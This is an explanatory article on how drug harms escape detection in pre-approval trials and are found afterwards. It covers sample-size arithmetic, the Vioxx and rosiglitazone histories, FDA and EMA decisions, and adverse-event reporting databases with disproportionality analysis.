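Doubling the number of people in trials only halves the upper limit on the risk. Going from 1,500 people to 3,000 lowers it from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. A harm at that rate would still affect thousands of people once the drug is in wide use.

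### Late harms

Recruiting more people does not help if the harm takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. In 2012 the EU approved Picato, a gel for actinic keratosis, which causes rough patches on sun-damaged skin. The trials had included 1,165 patients, and none had used the gel for more than three days. Later evidence linked it to a higher rate of skin cancer, and it left the market in 2020. Bouwman and colleagues blame the short exposure, but tumours take far longer than three days to grow, so detecting them would have required much longer follow-up after treatment. People with actinic keratosis are also already prone to skin cancer, which makes extra cases harder to notice.

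Adding up exposure can hide how briefly each person took the drug. A trial in which 12,000 people take a drug for a month and one in which 1,000 people take it for a year both total 1,000 patient-years, but only the year-long trial can reveal a harm that begins after six months of treatment. Some of the European reports gave exposure only in patient-years, which is one reason so many six-month figures were missing from the later count.

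### Patients unlike those in the trial

After approval, doctors may prescribe a drug to people its trials excluded. Suppose a drug injures 1 in 50 people with kidney disease and nobody else. A trial that excludes people with kidney disease will record no injuries from the drug, however many others it enrols.

Admitting a few such people helps only a little. If 40 of a trial's 2,000 participants are over 80 and no participant is harmed, the upper limit on the risk is 0.15% for the whole trial but 3/40, or 7.5%, for people over 80. The 0.15% limit applies to people over 80 only if their risk is the same as everyone else's.

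Pregnancy is the best-known gap. Merrell's thalidomide studies left out early pregnancy, and trials still often exclude pregnant women to protect the fetus. The first evidence about a drug's effects in pregnancy may therefore come from women who take it after approval. In 2025 the ICH published a draft guideline on including pregnant and breastfeeding people in trials, according to RAPS's *ICH announces new topics, draft guidelines*.

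### A small rise in a common disease

Some harms occur many times during the trials and still go undetected. Heart attacks are common among older people with diabetes, so when a patient has one, the doctor has little reason to suspect a drug. Duijnhoven and colleagues use the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, from Nissen and Wolski's disputed 2007 analysis. About 36 in 10,000 patients in the comparison groups had a heart attack. Nissen and Wolski estimated that the drug multiplied the odds by 1.43, which would raise the figure to about 51 in 10,000.

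The number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₂−p₁)².

Here p₁ is the risk without the drug, 0.0036, and p₂ is the risk with it, about 0.00515. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The formula gives about 28,500 people per group. A standard correction for counting whole patients raises this to about 30,000, the figure Duijnhoven and colleagues give, for a total of 60,000 people.

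In a trial of that size, about 108 heart attacks would be expected in the comparison group and 154 in the group taking the drug. With 1,000 people in each group, the expected numbers are about four and five, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Yet if a million people took the drug for as long as the patients in those trials, it would cause about 1,500 extra heart attacks.

Whether a trial can detect an increase in a disease depends as much on the size of the increase as on how common the disease is. For a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people, Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that a trial needs about 1,060 people per group to detect a tenfold rise, but about 23,500 to detect a doubling. Doctors noticed thalidomide's harm without a trial because it caused an enormous rise in a very rare defect, but they would probably not have noticed a drug that raised the rate of miscarriage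 by a tenth.

### How often regulators act after approval

The FDA often has to warn doctors about a harm after it has approved a drug. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the agency approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They looked for withdrawals on safety grounds, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and FDA safety communications. They found at least one for 71 drugs, or 32%. Half of those 71 had their first safety event more than 4.2 years after approval.

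Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, and the FDA left most of the affected drugs on sale. The count measures the agency's actions rather than the number of people harmed, and it excludes any harm not yet discovered.

Safety events were about 3.8 times as frequent for psychiatric drugs as for others. They were about twice as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on an early measure such as tumour shrinkage. Drugs approved close to the FDA's review deadline had nearly twice as many events as other drugs. Those reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as drugs with longer reviews, perhaps because the FDA moves fastest when the evidence is clear.

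Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found a higher share for cancer drugs in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. They examined 52 drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took some safety action on 36 of them (69%), typically about two years after approval. However, they also counted ordinary additions to label warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not, and only six drugs received a new boxed warning. The FDA later took safety action on 12 of the 13 drugs whose sponsors had to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies, compared with 24 of the other 39. This may be because sponsors who look for harm are more likely to find it, but the FDA may also have asked for these analyses where it already had concerns.

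### Larger trials or earlier approval

The French drug bulletin Prescrire argues that regulators should demand more before approval. *Premarketing trials: too few patients* (2014) complains that companies tend to enrol only as many people as they need to prove that a drug works, leaving patients to discover its other effects during routine use. It calls surveillance after approval "no substitute for thorough initial assessment" and urges stricter laws on trials.

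Duijnhoven and colleagues agree that too few people take drugs for long enough before approval. But they doubt that patients or doctors would accept the delay of much larger trials, and they think studies after approval are often better at finding rare harms. They propose following 1,000 to 1,500 people on long-term treatment. If that many took the drug for a year without a serious reaction, the upper limit on the risk would fall from 3% to between 0.2% and 0.3%.

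This looks worthwhile, because most sponsors of drugs for chronic diseases already enrol that many people and would mainly have to keep more of them on the drug for longer. Of the 84 standard drugs for chronic diseases in the 2013 study, 25 had already been taken for a year by more than 1,000 people. The change would do little to reveal rare harms, though. A trial would still need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000.

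Whether a trial of that size is worth the wait depends mostly on what patients can take in the meantime. Suppose a million people a year would use a new drug, and that it would prevent 1,000 deaths a year among them and cause 100. Delaying it by two years for a larger trial would lead to 1,800 more deaths on balance, and the trial would find a harm too small to change the decision. But if an older drug prevents just as many deaths without causing any, patients lose nothing by waiting. Approving the new drug early would then cause 100 needless deaths a year until someone noticed the harm, or about 420 in total if that took 4.2 years. Regulators have to choose the size of the trial before they know these numbers.

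The European counts do not show whether larger trials prevent withdrawals. Drugs that were later withdrawn had been tested on a median of 2,161 people, against 1,694 for other drugs, in the earlier study and 1,710 against 947 in the later one, but neither difference was statistically significant. Companies gave commercial reasons for 41 of the 42 withdrawals in the later study. Sponsors also tend to run their largest trials on drugs for common diseases, and rare harms from these drugs are easier to find because more people take them.

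American practice has moved towards less testing before approval. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the number of studies supporting each new drug fell steadily from 2016 to 2024, and that since 2017 the most common number has been one. An anonymous industry expert told Al-Faruque that the government should reverse the FDA's new single-trial default, or add controls, if it led to more safety events over the next five years or so. That period may be too short to judge the policy, because if drugs approved in 2026 follow the pattern that Downing and colleagues found, about half of those that eventually have a safety event will not have had one by early 2030.

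## Vioxx and rosiglitazone: two harms found after approval

In May 1999 the FDA approved two drugs that doctors later suspected of causing heart attacks. Merck's Vioxx (rofecoxib) relieved arthritis pain. Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, lowered blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. Heart attacks are common among people who take such drugs, so only a comparison of large groups could show an excess. For both drugs, the important comparisons came after approval.

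### The VIGOR trial

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 drives pain and inflammation, but COX-1 helps protect the stomach, so people who take these drugs for long periods can develop bleeding ulcers. Merck designed rofecoxib to block COX-2 but not COX-1.

Merck ran a trial called VIGOR in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to show that rofecoxib (Vioxx) spared the stomach. Half took naproxen and half took 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. For every 1,000 patients treated for a year, there were about eight fewer serious bleeds, perforations or blockages on rofecoxib than on naproxen. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against four on naproxen, or about six more for every 1,000 patients treated for a year.

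VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Naproxen does make platelets less sticky, as aspirin does. When the investigators published the trial in November 2000, they described the result as a reduction in heart attacks with naproxen, and Merck took the same view.

The difference was hard to explain as protection by naproxen. If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Researchers at the University of Bern later combined eleven observational studies and found about 14% fewer heart attacks among people taking naproxen. Studies funded by Merck found more protection than the others. A 14% reduction would make heart attacks 1.16 times (1/0.86) as frequent on rofecoxib as on naproxen, but VIGOR found them 5 times as frequent.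 VIGOR recorded so few heart attacks that chance could have exaggerated the difference, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 1.7 to 20. Even at a ratio of 1.7, naproxen would have had to prevent about 40% of heart attacks.

The FDA's advisers discussed the results in February 2001, and that September the agency warned Merck for playing down the heart attacks in its promotion. From April 2002 the label described the heart attacks in VIGOR, but as a precaution of unknown significance, alongside the trial's finding of fewer stomach problems. The FDA had to negotiate the wording with Merck, because Congress did not give it the power to order such changes until 2007.

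### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Merck set up the APPROVe trial to find out whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel polyps, but the trial also provided a long comparison of the drug with placebo. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) report in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* that it enrolled 2,586 people who had recently had a polyp removed. They took either 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo every day for up to three years, and outside panels judged each suspected heart attack or stroke without knowing which the patient had taken.

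Forty-six people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other confirmed clotting event, compared with 26 on placebo. The rate, adjusted for the time each person spent in the trial, was 1.92 times as high with rofecoxib (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Ten people died in each group. The trial's safety board recommended stopping the trial about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, after about 80 million people had taken it.

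Merck emphasised that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months. There were 22 events on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo in the first 18 months, compared with 24 on rofecoxib and 6 on placebo afterwards. If the risk did start late, short courses were safe and most earlier trials could not have found the harm. However, the investigators noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and the first period had too few events to rule out an early increase. They also reported a p-value of 0.01 for a change in risk over time, but acknowledged in a 2006 correction that the test they had planned gave 0.07. The Bern researchers found that the risk was about as high in trials shorter than six months as in longer ones, though the short trials had too few heart attacks to prove it.

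The first analysis also excluded events that occurred more than 14 days after a patient stopped treatment, and more people had stopped taking rofecoxib (32%) than placebo (25%). The investigators later followed participants for at least a year after treatment ended. The medical news site MDedge reports that the totals rose to 76 events with rofecoxib and 46 with placebo, so the 14-day rule did not cause the excess.

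### How early the warning was available

The Bern researchers examined when the risk could have been found by combining the trials. They collected 18 trials of rofecoxib in 25,273 patients with arthritis or back pain from FDA files and published papers, and added the results in the order they became available. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients. Heart attacks were 2.3 times as frequent on rofecoxib as on the comparison treatments (p = 0.010). The researchers concluded that the drug should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

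That conclusion is a little too strong for this evidence alone. VIGOR supplied nearly half of the heart attacks, so its problem with naproxen also affects the combined figure. Against placebo the ratio was 1.04, with a confidence interval from 0.34 to 3.12, which is consistent with both no added risk and a tripled risk. The researchers argued that the differences between comparison drugs could easily be chance, and that naproxen's effect was too small to matter. Merck could reply that its own pooled analysis of more than 28,000 patients had found no significant increase against placebo or against painkillers other than naproxen.

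A later analysis avoided the naproxen question by using only Merck's 30 placebo-controlled trials. It counted deaths from any cause as well as clotting events. According to HealthDay, 21 of those trials had finished by December 2000, and such events were 2.18 times as frequent with rofecoxib as with placebo, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). By April 2002, the month the label changed, the ratio had dropped to 1.39, but the p-value was 0.02 because there was much more data.

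By the end of 2000 there was good reason to suspect rofecoxib, and by the spring of 2002 the placebo trials alone would have met the usual standard of proof. Merck sold the drug for another two and a half years. The evidence in 2000 already justified restricting high doses and starting a trial designed to measure the risk, though a regulator could reasonably have hesitated to ban the drug then.

### What Merck knew

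The published VIGOR paper left out three of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib. The editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published it, learned of the three in 2001 from data released by the FDA, and assumed they had happened too late to include. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) reported that at least two of the VIGOR authors had known about all three more than four months before publication. The evidence was a memorandum dated 5 July 2000, which emerged in a court case in 2005. Someone had also deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted.

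Adding the three cases raises the ratio only from 4.25 to 5. Their more important effect is to weaken the paper's claim that the extra risk was confined to patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts. All three patients were outside that group, so including them raises the number of heart attacks among patients with no need for aspirin from nine to twelve on rofecoxib, compared with four on naproxen.

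The authors replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance, and they refused to correct the paper. The editors stood by their criticism because the trial had counted stomach problems for a month longer than heart attacks. Ending the count of harms before the count of benefits tends to make a drug look better than it is.

Merck was also testing rofecoxib against Alzheimer's disease. In April 2001, its statisticians counted every death in two of the Alzheimer's trials and found 34 on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo. In the report it sent to the FDA in July, Merck counted only deaths during treatment or soon after, which gave 29 on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo. The same method made roxadustat look safer than it was. Merck said that the causes of the extra deaths did not suggest the drug was responsible.

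Merck maintained throughout that it had behaved responsibly. It had arranged for outside panels to review heart problems in its trials from 1998, and it withdrew the drug within about a week of hearing the APPROVe results. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, without admitting fault. The documents show that Merck had information outsiders needed to judge whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, and that it repeatedly presented that information in the way that favoured the drug, but they do not show that Merck was certain the drug caused them.

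### Estimating the toll

Early in 2005 an FDA drug-safety officer and colleagues published a study of 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a California health plan, who had taken painkillers of this kind. They identified 8,143 members who had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death and compared each with up to four others of the same age and sex. The odds of these events were 1.59 times as high for people taking rofecoxib as for people taking celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug. At rofecoxib doses above 25 mg a day, the odds were 3.58 times as high, but only ten of the cases had been taking that much. Naproxen did not protect against these events.

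The study also estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. American pharmacies had filled 106.7 million prescriptions for the drug, 17.6% of them for high doses. The researchers took the increase in risk from Merck's own trials, which found a fivefold increase at high doses (VIGOR) and a twofold increase at ordinary doses (APPROVe). For the background risk, they used rates from earlier studies, which ranged from 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year.

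The published range implies about 7.3 million person-years of use, or roughly 25 days per prescription. At the lower background rate, those people would have had about 57,700 heart attacks without the drug. A doubled risk adds one extra case for each expected case, and a fivefold risk adds four:

57,700 × (0.824 × 1 + 0.176 × 4) ≈ 88,000.

Nearly half of that total depends on the fivefold figure, which came from 24 heart attacks in a comparison with naproxen. The same calculation gives roughly 50,000 to 75,000 extra cases with the ratios from the Kaiser study, which were 1.47 for ordinary doses and 3.58 for high ones. The true number could fall outside all these estimates, but tens of thousands of extra cases is plausible.

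The number of heart attacks a drug causes depends on how common they are without it, as well as on how much the drug multiplies the risk. In Merck's trials, patients in the comparison groups had about 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year. The rate was 11.6 among people prescribed rofecoxib in Tennessee's Medicaid program, more than 40% of whom had a history of heart disease. The Bern researchers' final estimate was that rofecoxib made heart attacks 2.24 times as frequent. They calculated that a year of treatment would therefore cause one extra heart attack for every 556 patients like those in the trials, and one for every 70 patients like those in Tennessee.

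### Rosiglitazone and the 42 trials

The FDA approved rosiglitazone because it lowered blood sugar. Doctors assumed that this would prevent the complications of diabetes, of which heart disease is the deadliest, but the trials were too small and short to test this. Regulators knew that the drug made patients retain fluid and could cause heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly. When European regulators authorised it in 2000, they asked the company to run a trial of its effects on the heart after it went on sale.

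While that trial was still under way, Nissen and Wolski (2007) combined 42 others in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*. They compared patients only with others in the same trial before combining the results, because the trials differed in their patients' initial risks and in how they divided patients between treatments. Some had put more than twice as many patients on rosiglitazone as on the comparison, and one large trial had done the reverse. The odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high on rosiglitazone (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98), and the odds of death from cardiovascular causes were 1.64 times as high (0.98 to 2.74). Simply adding up the heart attacks across trials would have made rosiglitazone look slightly safer, with 86 among 15,560 patients on the drug and 72 among 12,283 in the comparison groups.

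The meta-analysis of 42 rosiglitazone trials was possible only because GSK had put summaries of its trials on a public website, which it had agreed to do in 2004 to settle a lawsuit over an antidepressant. The site supplied 35 of the trials, 26 of which had never appeared in a journal.

Nissen and Wolski listed many of the weaknesses in their analysis. They had totals for each trial but no records of individual patients, so they could not tell when a heart attack had happened or whether the same patient had later died. Most of the trials had no panel to check the diagnoses. The lower limit of the confidence interval was 1.03, so reclassifying a few cases could have made the result statistically insignificant. Critics added that the analysis left out trials in which nobody had a heart attack or died of heart disease. When other statisticians included such trials and used different methods,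 they generally got smaller ratios that chance could explain.

However, GSK had already sent regulators its own combined analysis in 2006, which also suggested that rosiglitazone reduced the blood supply to the heart in some patients. The two analyses drew on much the same trials, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. But GSK's submission meant that regulators knew of the suspicion months before most doctors and patients did.

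### RECORD

Attention now turned to RECORD, the trial that European regulators had requested. Its organisers took the unusual step of publishing interim results in 2007, but these were inconclusive. *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Home, Pocock et al., 2009) reported the final results.

RECORD enrolled 4,447 patients whose diabetes was poorly controlled on metformin or a sulfonylurea, two standard drugs. Half added rosiglitazone and half added the other standard drug. Over an average of five and a half years, 321 people on rosiglitazone and 323 in the comparison group were hospitalized for a cardiovascular problem or died of one. The trial was designed to rule out a 20% increase in these events, and it did, with an upper confidence limit of 16%. But heart failure was twice as common with rosiglitazone, with 61 cases against 29.

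RECORD settled very little about heart attacks. The ratio was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63. That range includes both no effect and Nissen and Wolski's 1.43. Patients had fewer cardiovascular events than the investigators had expected, so the trial had less power than planned.

The trial was also open-label, meaning patients and doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone. The panel that judged the heart attacks did not know, but it could judge only the cases that reached it. FDA staff scientists argued that the trial had missed heart attacks, while the agency's leaders generally supported its findings, according to Medical Xpress (2013).

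### The split of 2010

Two new studies appeared on 28 June 2010. One compared elderly Americans taking rosiglitazone with others taking pioglitazone, the only similar drug on sale. The other, an update by Nissen and Wolski, found an "unfavorable benefit-to-risk ratio", as quoted in Formulary Watch's *Rosiglitazone use increases odds of myocardial infarction, confirmed*. European and American regulators reviewed the evidence over the summer, and both announced their decisions on 23 September.

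The European Medicines Agency (2010) recommended suspending rosiglitazone, concluding that the evidence as a whole supported an increased risk to the heart. The agency had already barred or restricted its use in patients with heart disease, and it found no further measure that would make the drug safe enough. The suspension would last until the company identified a group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks.

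The FDA kept rosiglitazone on sale but limited new prescriptions to patients whose blood sugar other medicines had failed to control and who could not take pioglitazone. People already taking it could continue. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, called the evidence of harm "not robust or consistent" but added that nothing reliable refuted it, in a memorandum quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve*. She described the restriction as "a matter of prudence" in WBUR's *U.S. Restricts, E.U. Bans Controversial Diabetes Pill* (2010).

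Both agencies thought a risk was possible but unproven, and they differed over what to do about it. The Europeans asked whether the drug still had a demonstrated advantage that justified the possible harm, while Woodcock asked whether the evidence of harm was strong enough to withdraw the drug. Since patients had other treatments, including pioglitazone, the European question seems the better one for new prescriptions. The FDA had a reasonable case for letting patients who were already doing well stay on the drug.

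The FDA also ordered GSK to have independent scientists re-examine RECORD, and halted TIDE, a trial that was to compare rosiglitazone directly with pioglitazone (*FDA and EMA Split on Fate of Avandia*, NEJM, 2010).

### The FDA changes its mind

The Duke Clinical Research Institute reviewed RECORD's records and reassessed the outcomes. It found no significant difference in the combined rate of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death, although there were slightly more heart attacks with rosiglitazone and slightly fewer strokes and deaths. In June 2013 the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 6 to loosen or remove the restrictions, although an FDA reviewer still argued against the trial. The NEJM account of the meeting stresses that members still had concerns about the drug. In November the FDA lifted the restrictions on who could receive it, saying that the new results did "not confirm the signal"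 from 2007, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013).

The re-examination answered the criticism of the original panel's judgments well. Duke's reviewers got a similar result, which would have been unlikely if the panel had misjudged many cases. But the trial was still open-label, and without more patients, the uncertainty about heart attacks was almost as wide as before. The FDA was right that RECORD did not confirm the signal, but the trial did not refute it either.

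By then few doctors were prescribing rosiglitazone, and the drug stayed off the European market. The FDA also told GSK that it no longer had to run a new trial (Healio, 2013), so the direct comparison with pioglitazone never took place. In 2020 another group analysed patient-level records that GSK had released from its trials and found more heart failure with rosiglitazone. For heart attacks, the group's estimate was 1.17, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.51. After two decades, it is still unclear whether the drug causes heart attacks.

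### Heart trials for every new diabetes drug

The dispute had meanwhile changed the rules for other drugs. In December 2008 the FDA told sponsors of new treatments for type 2 diabetes to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in patients taking the drug with the rate in a control group. Before approval, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the sponsor had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

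The number of events needed to exclude a ratio R, if the drug is in fact harmless and the groups are equal, is roughly

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln R)².

The 1.28 gives the trial a 90% chance of success. Excluding 1.8 takes about 122 events, and excluding 1.3 takes about 610. If 3% of patients have an event each year, that means about 4,000 patient-years before approval and 20,000 in total. The FDA had in effect added a stage. A sponsor could sell a drug after ruling out a large increase in risk, but then had to rule out a moderate one. Sponsors mostly enrolled people who already had heart disease, because events accumulate faster among them. As a result, the trials also included some of the kinds of patients that earlier trials had left out.

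The large trials that followed found no other diabetes drug with a clear excess of heart attacks, but they did produce unexpected results. Saxagliptin had no effect on the main measure in more than 16,000 patients, but 3.5% of those taking it were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 2.8% on placebo. Empagliflozin cut cardiovascular deaths by 38% among about 7,000 patients, and liraglutide reduced the combined rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. These benefits changed how doctors treat diabetes. The trials also raised a new concern when canagliflozin appeared to double the rate of amputations, but a later trial did not confirm the increase.

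Sponsors complained about the cost, and since no new diabetes drug had shown a harm like rosiglitazone's, the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in March 2020. It proposed instead that trials before approval should include at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug, with 1,500 people taking it for at least a year and 500 for at least two. The trials should also include several hundred patients with heart disease, several hundred with kidney disease and several hundred older patients. This is still far more than the 100 people for a year in the ICH guideline. The FDA no longer expects a separate heart trial for every drug, though it can ask for one if it sees a reason for concern. With 4,000 patient-years on the drug, an equally large control group and three events per 100 patients a year, there would be about 240 events, enough to exclude a ratio of about 1.5. But if lower-risk patients had only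 one event per 100 a year, there would be about 80, and the trials would probably miss an increase as large as the one Nissen and Wolski reported.

### Acting on a warning

Larger trials before approval would probably not have caught either harm. Duijnhoven and colleagues estimated that rosiglitazone would have needed a trial of 60,000 people, which no regulator would have asked for. With Vioxx, there was no decision point after approval. The VIGOR trial showed a fivefold difference in heart attacks, but neither Merck nor the FDA was obliged to settle the cause by a particular date. By the formula above, excluding a doubling of risk takes about 88 events. Among patients like those in Tennessee, a placebo-controlled trial no larger than VIGOR could have recorded that many in about a year. Giving a suspect drug to people with heart disease raises an ethical problem, but doctors were already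 prescribing it to them and no one was counting the results.

For rosiglitazone, European regulators did require a trial from the start, but its final results came nine years after approval. The trial had too few events to answer the most important question, and its open-label design gave critics a reason to reject any result. A required study is a useful gate only if it is big enough to give an answer and someone has decided beforehand what to do if the result is bad or inconclusive.

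In both cases outsiders raised the alarm using data that the companies had not chosen to publish in journals. The Bern researchers used FDA files, and Nissen and Wolski used a website that existed because of a lawsuit. GSK pleaded guilty in 2012 to leaving some safety data on Avandia out of its reports to the FDA. Summaries were enough to raise a suspicion but not to resolve it. The argument over rosiglitazone would have been shorter if independent researchers had been given the patient records in 2007. Independent checking of diagnoses also matters. In the Vioxx trials where an outside panel reviewed heart problems, heart attacks were 3.9 times as frequent on rofecoxib, compared with 0.8 times in the trials without such a panel.

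Earlier action on weaker evidence would have saved many Vioxx users from heart attacks. The same policy would also have removed some harmless drugs, and rosiglitazone may have been less dangerous to the heart than it seemed in 2007. People with diabetes had several other drugs, so most of them lost little when rosiglitazone became hard to get. The larger loss was information, because once the FDA had halted TIDE and doctors had stopped prescribing the drug, too few people were taking it to find out whether the alarm had been justified.

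## How harms are detected after approval

The alarms over Vioxx and rosiglitazone came from clinical trials, but regulators find most other suspected harms in large databases of reports from doctors, patients and companies. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed 1,201 potential signals, which are possible new links between a drug and a harm that might deserve investigation. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), 68% came from screening its database of reports.

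### From the patient to the database

Suppose a man's liver fails three weeks after he starts a new psoriasis drug, and his doctor suspects the drug. American doctors can report such suspicions to the FDA or the manufacturer, but reporting is voluntary, as De explains in *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports*.

The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a manufacturer to tell the FDA about any reaction that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of learning of it. A serious reaction kills, threatens life, leads to a hospital stay, disables someone or causes a birth defect. An unexpected reaction is missing from the drug's label or is worse than the label describes. For example, death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis. The company sends its other reports every quarter for three years and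 once a year after that. It must pass on a spontaneous report even if it believes the drug did not cause the reaction, and doing so is not an admission of fault.

Doctors in Britain have a professional duty, set out in the General Medical Council's *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices*, to send a Yellow Card for every serious suspected reaction. For products marked with a black triangle, most of which are new, they must report minor suspected reactions too.

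In the European Union, national agencies and companies send reports from doctors and patients to EudraVigilance, the EMA's database. They must do so within 15 days for serious reactions and 90 days for others. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) sets the minimum contents of a report: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected reaction and a medicine. At the end of 2025, EudraVigilance held 31.2 million reports about 17.9 million cases, since one case can produce several follow-up reports.

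The EMA forwards European cases to VigiBase, the WHO's global database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre runs in Sweden. VigiBase held 40 million reports from 159 countries in December 2024, according to Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2025).

One illness can enter a database several times if the doctor writes to the national agency, the patient telephones the company and a journal prints the case. Companies leave out patients' names to protect privacy, so software compares details such as age, sex, dates, drugs and reactions, and gives more weight to matches that are unlikely to be coincidences. Barrett and colleagues report that this works better than fixed rules. In 2025 the EMA assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates and created 106,666 merged reports.

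Assessors then have to judge whether the drug caused the harm. The American report form includes questions about whether the harm eased when the patient stopped the drug and whether it came back when the patient took it again. Assessors also consider the timing and other possible causes, which for liver failure include alcohol, viruses and other medicines. They often grade the link on a scale from "certain" to "unlikely". A single report is rarely enough to show whether the drug was the cause, so they look for similar cases.

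In 2025, the EMA closed 894 of 1,201 potential safety signals and sent 33 to its safety committee. The committee assessed 60 signals, including those from national agencies, and 26 led to new information for doctors and patients. The subjects ranged from eyelash growth in patients taking a cancer drug to elderly people needing hospital care after a chikungunya vaccine.

### Comparing reports with other reports

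Nobody can read millions of reports and remember every pattern. Regulators therefore use disproportionality analysis, which checks whether a harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Take a database of 100,000 reports:

| | Reports of the harm | Reports of anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 98,800 | 99,000 |

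The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

(20/1,000) ÷ (200/99,000) ≈ 9.9.

The reporting odds ratio compares the odds:

(20 × 98,800) ÷ (980 × 200) ≈ 10.1.

The 95% confidence interval for the first ratio runs from about 6.3 to 15.6, so chance is a poor explanation. A common rule is to flag a pair if it has at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a statistical test result that is unlikely to be due to chance.

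The ratio can be misleadingly high when a drug has few reports. If a drug has ten reports in total and one mentions this harm, that one report is about 45 times the 0.022 expected from the rest of the database. The Uppsala centre's method adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number, which lowers the ratio from 45 to 2.9. For the drug with 20 reports of the harm, it lowers the ratio only from 9.1 to 7.6.

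A ratio of 9.9 does not mean that the drug makes the harm 9.9 times as likely, because the table doesn't include the number of people who took the drug. Twenty cases would be 1 in 500 among 10,000 users and 1 in 500,000 among 10 million, but the ratio would be 9.9 either way. *Spontaneous adverse drug reactions reported in a thirteen-year pharmacovigilance program* points out that the true number of cases is also missing, because many people who were harmed never file a report.

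The ratio also depends on what people choose to report. If a news story prompts 40 more reports of the harm, the ratio rises to about 29, although the drug is no more dangerous. If instead 4,000 users report nausea, the ratio drops to about 2. If the original 20 reports describe only 12 patients, the correct figure is about 6. De lists media attention, lawsuits and time on the market among the influences on reporting. Doctors also tend to report more about new drugs, which is known as the Weber effect. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* mentions it as one of several patterns that researchers cannot separate.

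Reports about one product can hide a problem with another. If "all other drugs" includes a vaccine with thousands of reports of the same harm, that harm makes up a larger share of the comparison reports, and the drug's ratio falls. The EMA has studied this masking effect for COVID-19 vaccines. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *VigiBase Custom Searches* advises researchers to use the data to generate hypotheses but not to test them.

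### How many reactions go unreported

To measure under-reporting, researchers search intensively for reactions, for example by examining every patient on a ward, and then check how many were reported to the scheme. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) covers 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions were unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

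Most serious reactions also went unreported. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95% even for serious reactions. In studies that each looked at one serious reaction to one drug, it was 85%.

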